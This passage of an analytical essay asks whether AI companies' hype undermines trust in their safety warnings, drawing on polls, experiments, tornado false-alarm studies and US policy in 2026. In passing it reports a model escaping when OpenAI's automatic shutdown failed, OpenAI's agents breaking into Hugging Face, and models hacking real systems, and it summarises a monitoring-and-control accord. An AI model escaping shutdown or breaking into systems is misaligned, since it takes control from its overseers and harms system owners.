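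| Politico, September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

A writer could accurately quote the first row to show that the public dismisses the danger, or the last row to show panic. People can consistently think extinction is unlikely and still be concerned about it, as most of us are about house fires. The 27% and the 41% also come from polls taken before the September warnings, and the other figures from polls taken after them, so the table can't show how much of the spread is due to wording alone.

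The word "AI" means different things to different people. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Someone who thinks of a chatbot that gets recipes wrong may answer a question about human survival differently from someone who thinks of a machine that runs a power station.

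Another problem with questions about trust is that trust has several parts. On November 13, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked Americans for a rating without specifying what the leaders should be trusted to do. In September, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked Britons more narrowly whether AI companies can control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. A person could reasonably give opposite answers to the two. Someone who read OpenAI's disclosure that its automatic shutdown had failed when a model escaped in September might think better of the company's honesty and worse of its competence. Honesty matters most for the dispute about hype, but a question about trustworthiness "in general" does not separate it from the other parts of trust.

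### Three years of warnings

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found no fall in Americans' fear of extinction since the company leaders signed their statement in 2023. The share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives was effectively unchanged, going from 45% to 44%. One would expect fear to have fallen if hype and unfulfilled warnings had produced a general cry-wolf effect.

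This is the best survey evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect, but it could hide a weaker one. AI systems improved greatly in those three years, which by itself should have made people more worried. If, for example, the improvement raised concern among conservatives by 15 points and irritation at exaggerated claims lowered it by 15, the poll would show no change.

The flat line has other possible explanations. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and many conservatives may have adopted his view. People also change their political labels, so the conservatives of 2026 are not all the same people as those of 2023. A conservative who became frightened of AI and disliked the administration's policy might now identify as a moderate.

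Who gives the warning may also matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that, in focus groups, citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, while the story of the Hugging Face break-in persuaded people in both camps.

The size of the partisan gap in concern about AI depends on what level of concern is counted. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 10 points. Landymore reported that the two groups were equally likely to think the end almost certain. A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points. A year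 earlier, the research group Clearer Thinking had found no statistically significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI, although its measure combined 16 different worries, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems. The parties may have moved apart since then, or Republicans may worry almost as often as Democrats but less intensely or about different things.

General attitudes towards AI have not closely followed the amount of hype. According to Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University (Gallup, 2026), Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Company leaders made bold claims while attitudes were improving, including Altman's forecast of superintelligence and Amodei's forecast about AI-written code. If such claims steadily reduced goodwill, attitudes should have worsened then. The claims could still have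 reduced goodwill later, once people had time to compare the promises with the products.

Worry about jobs is at least as plausible an explanation for the cooling as exaggerated claims. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a late-June survey, found that Americans had become more concerned about AI over the years, that concern among young adults was still rising, and that more people feared losing work to it. Young adults are also the people looking for their first job, and a graduate who blames AI for a year of rejected applications could dislike OpenAI without ever having heard it make a false claim.

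In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from its March survey. Between the two surveys, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Coxon resigned. Those events apparently did little to change this expectation. They could still have changed opinions about extinction, since few people would think of extinction when asked about day-to-day life.

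The earlier survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that by March Americans were already using AI more but thinking worse of it, and that trust in it remained low. Many people use products they distrust, so sales figures are a poor guide to whether the public believes a company.

Americans also doubt that government will manage AI well. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), on a poll in October by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported that eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control but that people had little confidence in either political party to manage it. In the May poll by CBS News, 67% said that government policy probably or certainly would not make sure people use AI in appropriate ways. Exaggeration by AI companies can't explain why people doubt Congress, and part of the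 distrust of the industry may come from a wider distrust of powerful institutions.

### Britain

Britons, like Americans, seem to combine worry about AI with dislike of the companies that make it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described rising concern in the week of the September warnings. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reports that about three in five Britons are not fans of the large AI companies. Britons heard the same executives but have a different government and job market, so American politics can't be the only cause of the pattern.

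However, people can dislike an AI company and still believe its warnings. One person may dislike it because they think it is lying about the danger, and another because they think it is telling the truth and building the technology anyway. A survey question about favourability doesn't distinguish between the two.

YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* also reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular in Britain than AI firms. This is striking if the companies' statements are taken literally, because AI companies have said their products might kill everyone and cigarette makers have not. Perhaps people give AI companies some credit for admitting the danger, which the tobacco industry denied for decades. Or they may judge companies by the harm they have already done, and far more people have lost a relative to smoking than to AI. The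 second explanation seems more likely, because most people know more about lung cancer than about how open companies have been about their products' risks.

### Belief without urgency

A warning can have little effect even when people believe it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), published in the magazine The Argument, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the survey, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all those surveyed thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

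So 27% of respondents expected AI to end the species, but only about 2% of all respondents both expected this and ranked AI among their top two concerns. Most of the 6% who ranked AI that highly therefore don't think extinction is likely. They are presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs, data centres or their children.

Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which is one reading. Another is that, because a ranking forces people to leave things out, a voter who can't pay her rent may put the cost of living and health care first and still care a great deal about AI. The published result mentions no deadline for the extinction question, so some voters may have been thinking of a distant century. Others may believe that no politician can do anything about extinction and so see little point in voting on it.

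Many of the answers may not express firm beliefs. Most people have rarely been asked whether AI will cause human extinction, and some will make up an answer on the spot because the interviewer wants one. Such an answer has no direct consequences for the person giving it, like the messages in the theory of cheap talk. If a voter truly expected extinction within her lifetime, that belief would presumably affect at least her ranking of political issues. The gap between 27% and 2% therefore gives some reason to doubt that the frightening figures in other polls measure deep conviction.

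In June 2026, many people said they believed the worst about AI but gave it low priority. This matters for the argument about crying wolf, because low priority was a more obvious problem than disbelief. Hype might contribute to that as well, since people who have heard for years that AI is about to change everything may agree out of habit without treating it as urgent. The survey can't show whether that is happening. It also came before the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings, either of which may have raised AI in voters' rankings.

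### Why polls can't isolate the effect of hype

Politico's poll began five days after Coxon's resignation and a day after news that Altman and Musk had backed Amodei's call to slow down, so the answers may reflect an unusual week. People who had just read that a researcher quit over the danger had a new reason to think the warnings were sincere. Repeating the marketing question in a quiet month, or soon after a company had been caught making a false boast, would show whether the 26% is stable.

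Some of the views in the September polls certainly predated September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Asked about AI's effect on the country over the next decade, 42% expected it to be negative and 17% positive. Most of the 86% who backed independent standards in September were therefore probably not responding to that month's news.

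Survey figures like these can't establish causes, though advocates on both sides are tempted to read causes into them. *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, from Public Citizen, sets public distrust beside years of company warnings about catastrophe and job losses, and suggests that the warnings left the public unconvinced. That may be right, but in the same years people also saw chatbots make mistakes, data centres go up near their homes and employers announce layoffs, and a poll taken at the end can't separate the effects of each. Even if trust falls after a company exaggerates, the exaggeration may have caused the fall, or both may have followed from something else, such as competition between companies that led to rushed products and louder announcements.

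Separate polls also miss changes that cancel out. If a fifth of the public becomes more trusting and another fifth becomes less so, the total stays the same. Interviewing the same people again avoids this problem. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 1,320 members of an online panel the same core questions in June and July. They can see whether each person who answered both times changed their opinion.

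A panel like that could better isolate the effect of hype. In an invented example, trust in AI companies falls from 40% to 30% among people who heard that a famous demonstration was staged, and from 40% to 32% among people who never heard of it. The news about the demonstration could then explain at most about 2 of the 10 points. An ordinary poll would show a large drop after the scandal, and readers might wrongly blame the scandal for most of it.

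Even those 2 points would be uncertain, because people who follow news about staged demonstrations differ from people who don't. They may read more AI news of every kind, including stories about lawsuits and break-ins, and they may already have been more inclined to turn against the companies. To rule that out, researchers have to randomly assign who sees the exaggerated claim.

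## What experiments show about warnings, exaggeration and trust

To test whether hype weakens trust in warnings, researchers could randomly assign people to read either an accurate or an exaggerated claim from an AI company about its new model. A week later, both groups would learn how the model had really performed. They would then read the same danger warning from that company and say how likely they thought the danger was and how much they trusted the company. Because the groups were chosen at random, the exaggeration would be the likely cause of any clear difference between them.

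No published experiment appears to have tested whether exaggerated claims by AI companies weaken trust in their safety warnings. Several have tested part of the question, such as whether a warning about AI changes people's views. Other fields offer more evidence, because people have long had to decide whether to believe storm forecasters who were wrong last time or companies that advertise their own good conduct.

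People who learn that a model is less capable than its maker claimed have good reason to worry less about its misuse, even if they still trust the company. The full test would therefore need two warnings, one about misuse and one about harm from the model's mistakes. People would be trusting the company less if the exaggeration lowered their belief in both warnings, but if they doubted only the misuse warning, they would be responding to what they had learned about the model.

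Trust and belief also need separate measures, because a person can trust AI-generated information in general and still make no use of a particular article. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* did something similar. It asked people how far they trusted AI-generated information in general, then used questions about a topic to measure how far one misleading article had influenced them. Experiments can also separate suspicion of a speaker's motives from general caution by comparing two groups like those in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Before a chatbot tried to change their views, one group read a general warning, and another read the same warning plus an account of the chatbot's motives.

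The test would also have to be large. Suppose 50% of people believe the danger warning after an accurate claim and 45% believe it after an exaggerated one. The researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### Varying who gives the warning

An experiment in China came closest to testing whether the source of an AI warning matters. In April 2026, Zhang showed 635 adults a mock post from the social network Weibo about a risk of AI (*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). The post was randomly attributed to AI companies, scientists, governments, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. Zhang measured how credible people found the information, how much they feared AI, and how much they trusted AI before and after reading.

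Zhang published the raw data in June with a description of the method, but did not report there which source people found most credible. The experiment had about 106 people per source, so it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more between two sources. (For men's heights, that is about an inch.) The experiment also didn't test warnings from former employees, which may be the most interesting case, and participants hadn't first seen any of the sources exaggerate.

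Accusing a source of bias can weaken its message even when the message is correct. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Those who had first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their political side changed their minds less than those who had read a neutral message.

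Critics who describe a company's warnings as marketing might have the same effect on belief in those warnings, including true ones. But political bias and commercial interest are different grounds for suspicion. People may think a politically hostile chatbot is trying to mislead them, while a company that wants their money could still have a reason to tell them the truth. The participants could also question the chatbot's arguments during the conversation, which readers of a company's warning usually can't do.

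Political scientists have also studied the opposite case, in which a speaker says something against their own interest. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2017) tested ways of correcting the false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. As Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's theory would predict, the correction worked best when it came from a Republican, whose party stood to gain from the rumour.

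In AI, Berinsky's result applies best to a company's admission that a safeguard failed or to criticism from a researcher like Coxon. Nobody seems to have tested how much more people believe either of these than an ordinary warning from a chief executive.

### Do warnings about AI change what people think?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times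 so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

The existential headlines raised people's estimate of the danger. When asked on a five-point scale whether AI could cause catastrophic harm, people who had read them averaged 0.28 points higher than the control group in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. That is about the same as one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not changing their rating.

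The results for present harms were mixed. In the first experiment, the existential headlines slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause such harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, people who read the headlines thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the critics had feared. But in the third, larger experiment, their scores on the same question were 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

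Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the fall of 0.42 was narrowly short of statistical significance. A rough calculation from the published figures also suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with the third experiment's results.

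The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers take present harms less seriously. The paper's title is still a little too broad. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems. A reader can rate both kinds of harm highly, but newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time. Whittaker's complaint is partly about how institutions use their time, which individual readers' ratings can't settle. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the subject of the headlines rather than who was giving the warning, so they didn't test trust in companies.

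Another common complaint is that companies inflate their products by describing them in human terms, as systems that "think" or "decide". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans articles about chatbots' underlying models or about recommendation systems. Half the articles used human terms, and the rest gave the same information in more mechanical language. When they pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence on 12 of 13 measures favoured little or no difference between the two styles. The measures included whether AI will replace doctors and who is responsible when it does harm.

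This result is somewhat reassuring for people who write about AI, but the articles were neutral in substance. An experiment on word choice doesn't show how people respond to a false demonstration, such as Google's Gemini video, which misled viewers about what the model had done.

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. Companies that warn of danger may therefore weaken public confidence in the tests they ask people to rely on.

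The change in views of society is the better supported of the two findings. Hou and colleagues asked about society in the same words before and after the reading. For safety testing, they used a different set of questions each time, and everyone got the two sets in the same order, so some of the apparent loss of confidence could come from the change in questions. They had included these 97 readers mainly to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind, and they compared the readers' answers only with those same readers' earlier answers.

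### An evening at Harvard

A live event can expose people to a warning for much longer than a headline does. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book about superintelligent AI that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He spoke for about 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions.

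For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

The rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the reported medians are the midpoints of those ranges. The median moved up by one range, which counts as 20 points. But 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

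The people who changed their estimates were mostly those who knew least about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 lowered their estimates and the rest didn't change them. With so few experts, those two decreases could easily be due to chance.

There was no control group, so something other than the arguments may have caused some of the change. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to skip the second. Soares also helped measure the success of his own talk. The audience had chosen to attend an evening about human extinction, and its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with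 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

Even if the talk caused the whole change, the survey wouldn't show whether people would believe an AI company that said the same things. Soares opposes what the companies are doing and doesn't sell AI, although he had a book to sell. A useful follow-up would give the same talk to randomly chosen audiences, introducing the speaker to some as a company executive and to others as a critic.

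*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, also found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have made the others more worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn them. The pattern did not appear at Harvard, where people who knew more about the subject were not significantly more or less worried than everyone else at the start of the evening.

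People can accept a warning without wanting to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and warnings about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. This fits the poll in which a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their main concerns. Extinction would therefore be a poor subject for a company that wanted to move the public through fear. It could still impress investors or recruits, whom the test didn't examine separately.

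### Storms that never came

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that forecasters can't confirm a tornado at the place and time they gave. The share varies by area, so researchers can compare areas to look for a cry-wolf effect.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of warnings that were false alarms, after allowing for other differences. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, they expected between 12% and 29% more deaths.

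Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 households after 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks. The share of false alarms in a county helped to predict whether people there had taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter.

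However, the share of false alarms in a county did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. This is a problem for the usual explanation, that residents ignore warnings because they have noticed that many were false. Residents may respond to past experience without being able to estimate how common false alarms were, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects how people behave. The interviews covered only 17 events, each in one county, so a few unusual counties could also have produced much of the result.

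In four surveys of more than 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual share of false alarms in people's counties didn't predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, possibly because they paid more attention to the weather. False alarms made up about 87% of warnings in the average participant's county, and about 30% of participants lived where every recent warning had been false. Because the rate was close to 100% in so many places, an effect would have been harder to detect.

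A laboratory experiment avoids the problem of comparing different places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Salting the roads cost money, as did leaving them untreated if they froze. Participants saw a temperature forecast, and some also received advice on whether to salt. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 people took part.

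In an experiment on weather decisions, one group received 45 recommendations to salt roads, of which 29 (64%) were false alarms. Another group received 56, of which 38 (68%) were false alarms. The second group followed the advice less often and trusted it less, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. LeClerc and Joslyn described the effect as moderate and knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had shown one for weather decisions. Lim and colleagues add that reducing false alarms did not significantly increase compliance. Warnings worked best when they included a probability, according to the press release's headline.

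Outside experiments, people can stop responding to warnings almost entirely. The mayor of Carnation, the town with the faulty siren, told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and waited for residents, but "nobody's coming up". This is only an anecdote, and the residents had a better reason to ignore a faulty siren than people have to ignore an imperfect forecast.

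When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm in weather warnings, about 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of those talked of being lied to. People who gave the second kind of definition also tended to think false alarms were more common, though the link was weak. Weather warnings come from a public service that doesn't profit from storms. An AI company with shares to sell may get less benefit of the doubt, so on this point the weather studies could understate the danger to AI companies' credibility.

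In another respect, the weather studies could overstate the effect. A tornado warning expires within hours, and people in a stormy county may see dozens of warnings fail. Few AI warnings can fail so quickly, so the weather evidence applies best to warnings about specific harms in the near future, such as Amodei's botnet forecast. There are also fewer of these than tornado warnings, so people have less of a record to learn from.

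Tornado warnings and AI warnings also call for different responses. A family that doubts the forecast can still go to the basement for half an hour and lose very little. A government that limits AI development gives up possible benefits for years, so it has reason to demand more confidence in the person giving the warning. People may keep sheltering from doubtful tornadoes long after they would have stopped supporting burdensome AI rules on the word of an equally unreliable source.

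Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning only when they are more certain, but they then miss more storms. They had raised their threshold by 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties about equally, which suggested that forecasters couldn't save lives by trading one for the other. An AI company that warned only when it was nearly certain would likewise protect its credibility but sometimes say nothing before a real disaster. Stating a probability, as in the salting experiment, seems a better way to protect credibility without staying silent.

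### Green advertising and stated motives

Experiments on greenwashing are closer to the complaint that AI companies break their safety promises. For *Perceived Greenwashing* (2014), Nyilasy, Gangadharbatla and Paladino told people about a company with either a good or a poor environmental record. Some people also saw an advertisement about the company's care for the environment. A poor record hurt people's opinion of the company more if they had seen the advertisement.

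If AI companies are like the companies Nyilasy and colleagues studied, one that weakens its safety framework will lose more goodwill than a rival that never had one. Unfortunately, that would give companies a reason to promise nothing. But the study measured attitudes to a brand, and people could think less of an AI company without doubting its warnings more.

The motive a company gives for its good deeds also matters. In experiments about energy companies that invest in environmental measures, people were quicker to suspect greenwashing when a company said it was acting for the environment than when it gave a business reason (De Vries, Terwel and colleagues, 2015, *Sustainability or Profitability?*).

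An AI company might therefore be more convincing if it said it delayed a model because it would lose customers after a break-in, rather than because it cares about humanity. People easily believe that any company wants to keep its customers. Anthropic's claim to put safety first may invite more suspicion than a plain statement of self-interest would, even if the claim is true. Still, an energy company that cites profit is explaining an investment, and people don't have to take its word that pollution is bad. An AI company also has to persuade them that the danger exists, which takes more than a believable motive.

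### Does caution cost publicity?

Companies might defend exaggeration by arguing that nobody would notice a more careful announcement. The best evidence on this comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers they described and the news stories that followed. Of these releases, 40% gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, 33% overstated evidence of cause and effect, and 36% of those about animal research overstated what it meant for people.

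When a press release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. Yet Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage. They hadn't assigned the exaggeration at random, so universities may have exaggerated mainly when a finding was dull, and the exaggeration may have made up for the dullness.

A later trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), dealt with this problem. For each of 312 releases from nine press offices, the researchers randomly chose whether to suggest headlines and claims that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit caution about cause and effect, both, or neither. They found no evidence that the more careful releases got less coverage. Press offices didn't always adopt the suggestions, which made the groups more alike and a small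 loss of coverage harder to detect.

OpenAI and Anthropic should find it easier than a university to get attention for a careful announcement, since journalists already follow their releases. The health studies are a weaker guide to how well reporters will check AI claims, because a reporter can compare a university's press release with the published paper but often has no access to the AI model behind an announcement. If reporters repeat exaggerations they could have checked against a paper, they will probably also repeat exaggerations about a model they can't test. The trial also measured news coverage, and a company may care more about investors, whose response to a bold claim might not show up in a count of news stories.

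None of these press-release studies measured whether readers lost trust in science. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, argues that such a loss could build up unnoticed. People in wealthy countries say they trust research overall, although pockets of distrust exist, and researchers win grants by promising more than they are likely to deliver. He compares science to a machine part that looks sound while its metal slowly weakens, until the part breaks. He has no experiment to support the comparison, and he acknowledges that researchers have not yet developed the early-warning signs that could test it.

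An hour-long experiment would miss that kind of damage in AI as well. Hou and colleagues make the same point about human-like language, which might have an effect only after repeated exposure. To test for slow damage, researchers could pay several thousand people to read a weekly digest of AI news for a year. A randomly chosen half would read the companies' boldest claims as announced, with corrections arriving months later, as they do in real life. The other half would read versions of the same claims limited to what the evidence supported. Whenever a company issued a new danger warning, the researchers would ask both groups whether they believed it.

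## How governments and courts have responded

Unlike participants in an experiment, officials must decide whether to respond to a warning by spending money, writing rules or opening investigations. Their actions are therefore another test of which warnings people believe, though an imperfect one. Officials may regulate because voters are afraid, or believe a warning but do nothing because they are more afraid of falling behind China.

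### Acting on a company's word

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and suggested that a new agency license the most powerful models. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

The senators were receptive, but they didn't all understand the warning the same way. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's 2015 remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman still hadn't said what his worst fear was. Blumenthal seems to have thought Altman was sincere but taken his warning to be milder than the remark he had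 just read aloud.

That September, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body much like the one Altman had suggested, but Congress never created it. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies release powerful models. Senators could therefore no longer rely on his first testimony as a guide to what OpenAI wanted.

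Officials responded faster to Claude Mythos. In April 2026, the week Anthropic announced the model, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of several large banks to a meeting about the risk to their computer systems. Almost no outside test results were public yet, so Bessent and Powell were probably relying mostly on what Anthropic had told the public and the government. But a meeting takes little effort, and someone who gave Anthropic's claims a one in five chance of being right would still want the banks to hear about them.

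Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos itself, and by June the US government had its own result from the authorised test in which the model found flaws in classified systems. Officials in both countries could then act on the danger without trusting Anthropic. This was possible because a hacking test takes days and hurts nobody. No government has a comparable test for the risk of human extinction, so officials who want to act on that risk must rely on arguments, smaller incidents, or people whose motives they may doubt.

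Some members of Congress still want to act on warnings about superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. Legislators can introduce bills easily, so this one is modest evidence of how worried Congress is. It is better evidence that companies can't control how officials respond to a warning, since a company that hoped fear would lead to convenient rules would not want a ban on the product it is trying to build.

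### Suspicion in the Trump administration

Before the September warnings, influential people in Washington already supported the charge that AI companies spread fear to win favourable rules. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation. Two months later President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The administration had other reasons to dislike those laws, including the burden on companies of following many sets of rules, so the accusation may have been more a justification for the policy than its cause.

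Trump first responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by blaming "negative" forces (AFP, *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces*, 2026). A day later he said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, 2026). He also called the concerns a hoax (TechSpot, *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*), which implies that the warnings are insincere as well as inaccurate. That charge fits Amodei poorly, because he was discussing the danger years before he had a company to promote.

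Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, made a more careful case. Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could agree on a slower pace, since competitors who agree to limit what they make normally break antitrust law. Ferguson said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By the end of the month he had gone further, claiming that AI firms were trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would serve as a "moat" against smaller competitors, as Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

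Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree on a slowdown could use their meetings to divide up customers or raise prices. But a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would also have to request an antitrust exemption. The terms of the exemption would be better evidence of a company's motives than the request itself. A company that cared only about safety should accept a narrow exemption that puts government officials in the meetings and gives the companies no power to keep out new competitors.

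In these remarks, Ferguson and Sacks objected to what the companies stood to gain, and neither complained that earlier warnings had proved false. The cry-wolf effect therefore doesn't explain their distrust well, and a better forecasting record might do little to reduce it.

The administration also had political reasons to discount the warnings. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Trump sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A president with that ambition would resist a slowdown even if he thought the warnings were partly right.

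### The White House accord

On September 29, about two weeks after dismissing the concerns, Trump signed an agreement on AI safety with six companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a page of terms and a page of signatures, including those of Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Its terms, as summarised by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, call for four layers of control over frontier models:

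1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and use. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

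The accord's four layers of control would be unnecessary for a harmless product, so they are hard to reconcile with the view that AI safety concerns are a hoax. The simplest explanation is that the White House took some dangers seriously and dismissed others. The accord covers hacking and weapons, and throughout the summer companies had disclosed that their models had hacked real systems. It does not include Amodei's larger claim that the whole industry must slow down.

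The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Walker noted that its rules resemble what the companies were already doing, so signing required little of them and is weak evidence of concern on either side. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" and, by Basu's account, treated the matter as settled.

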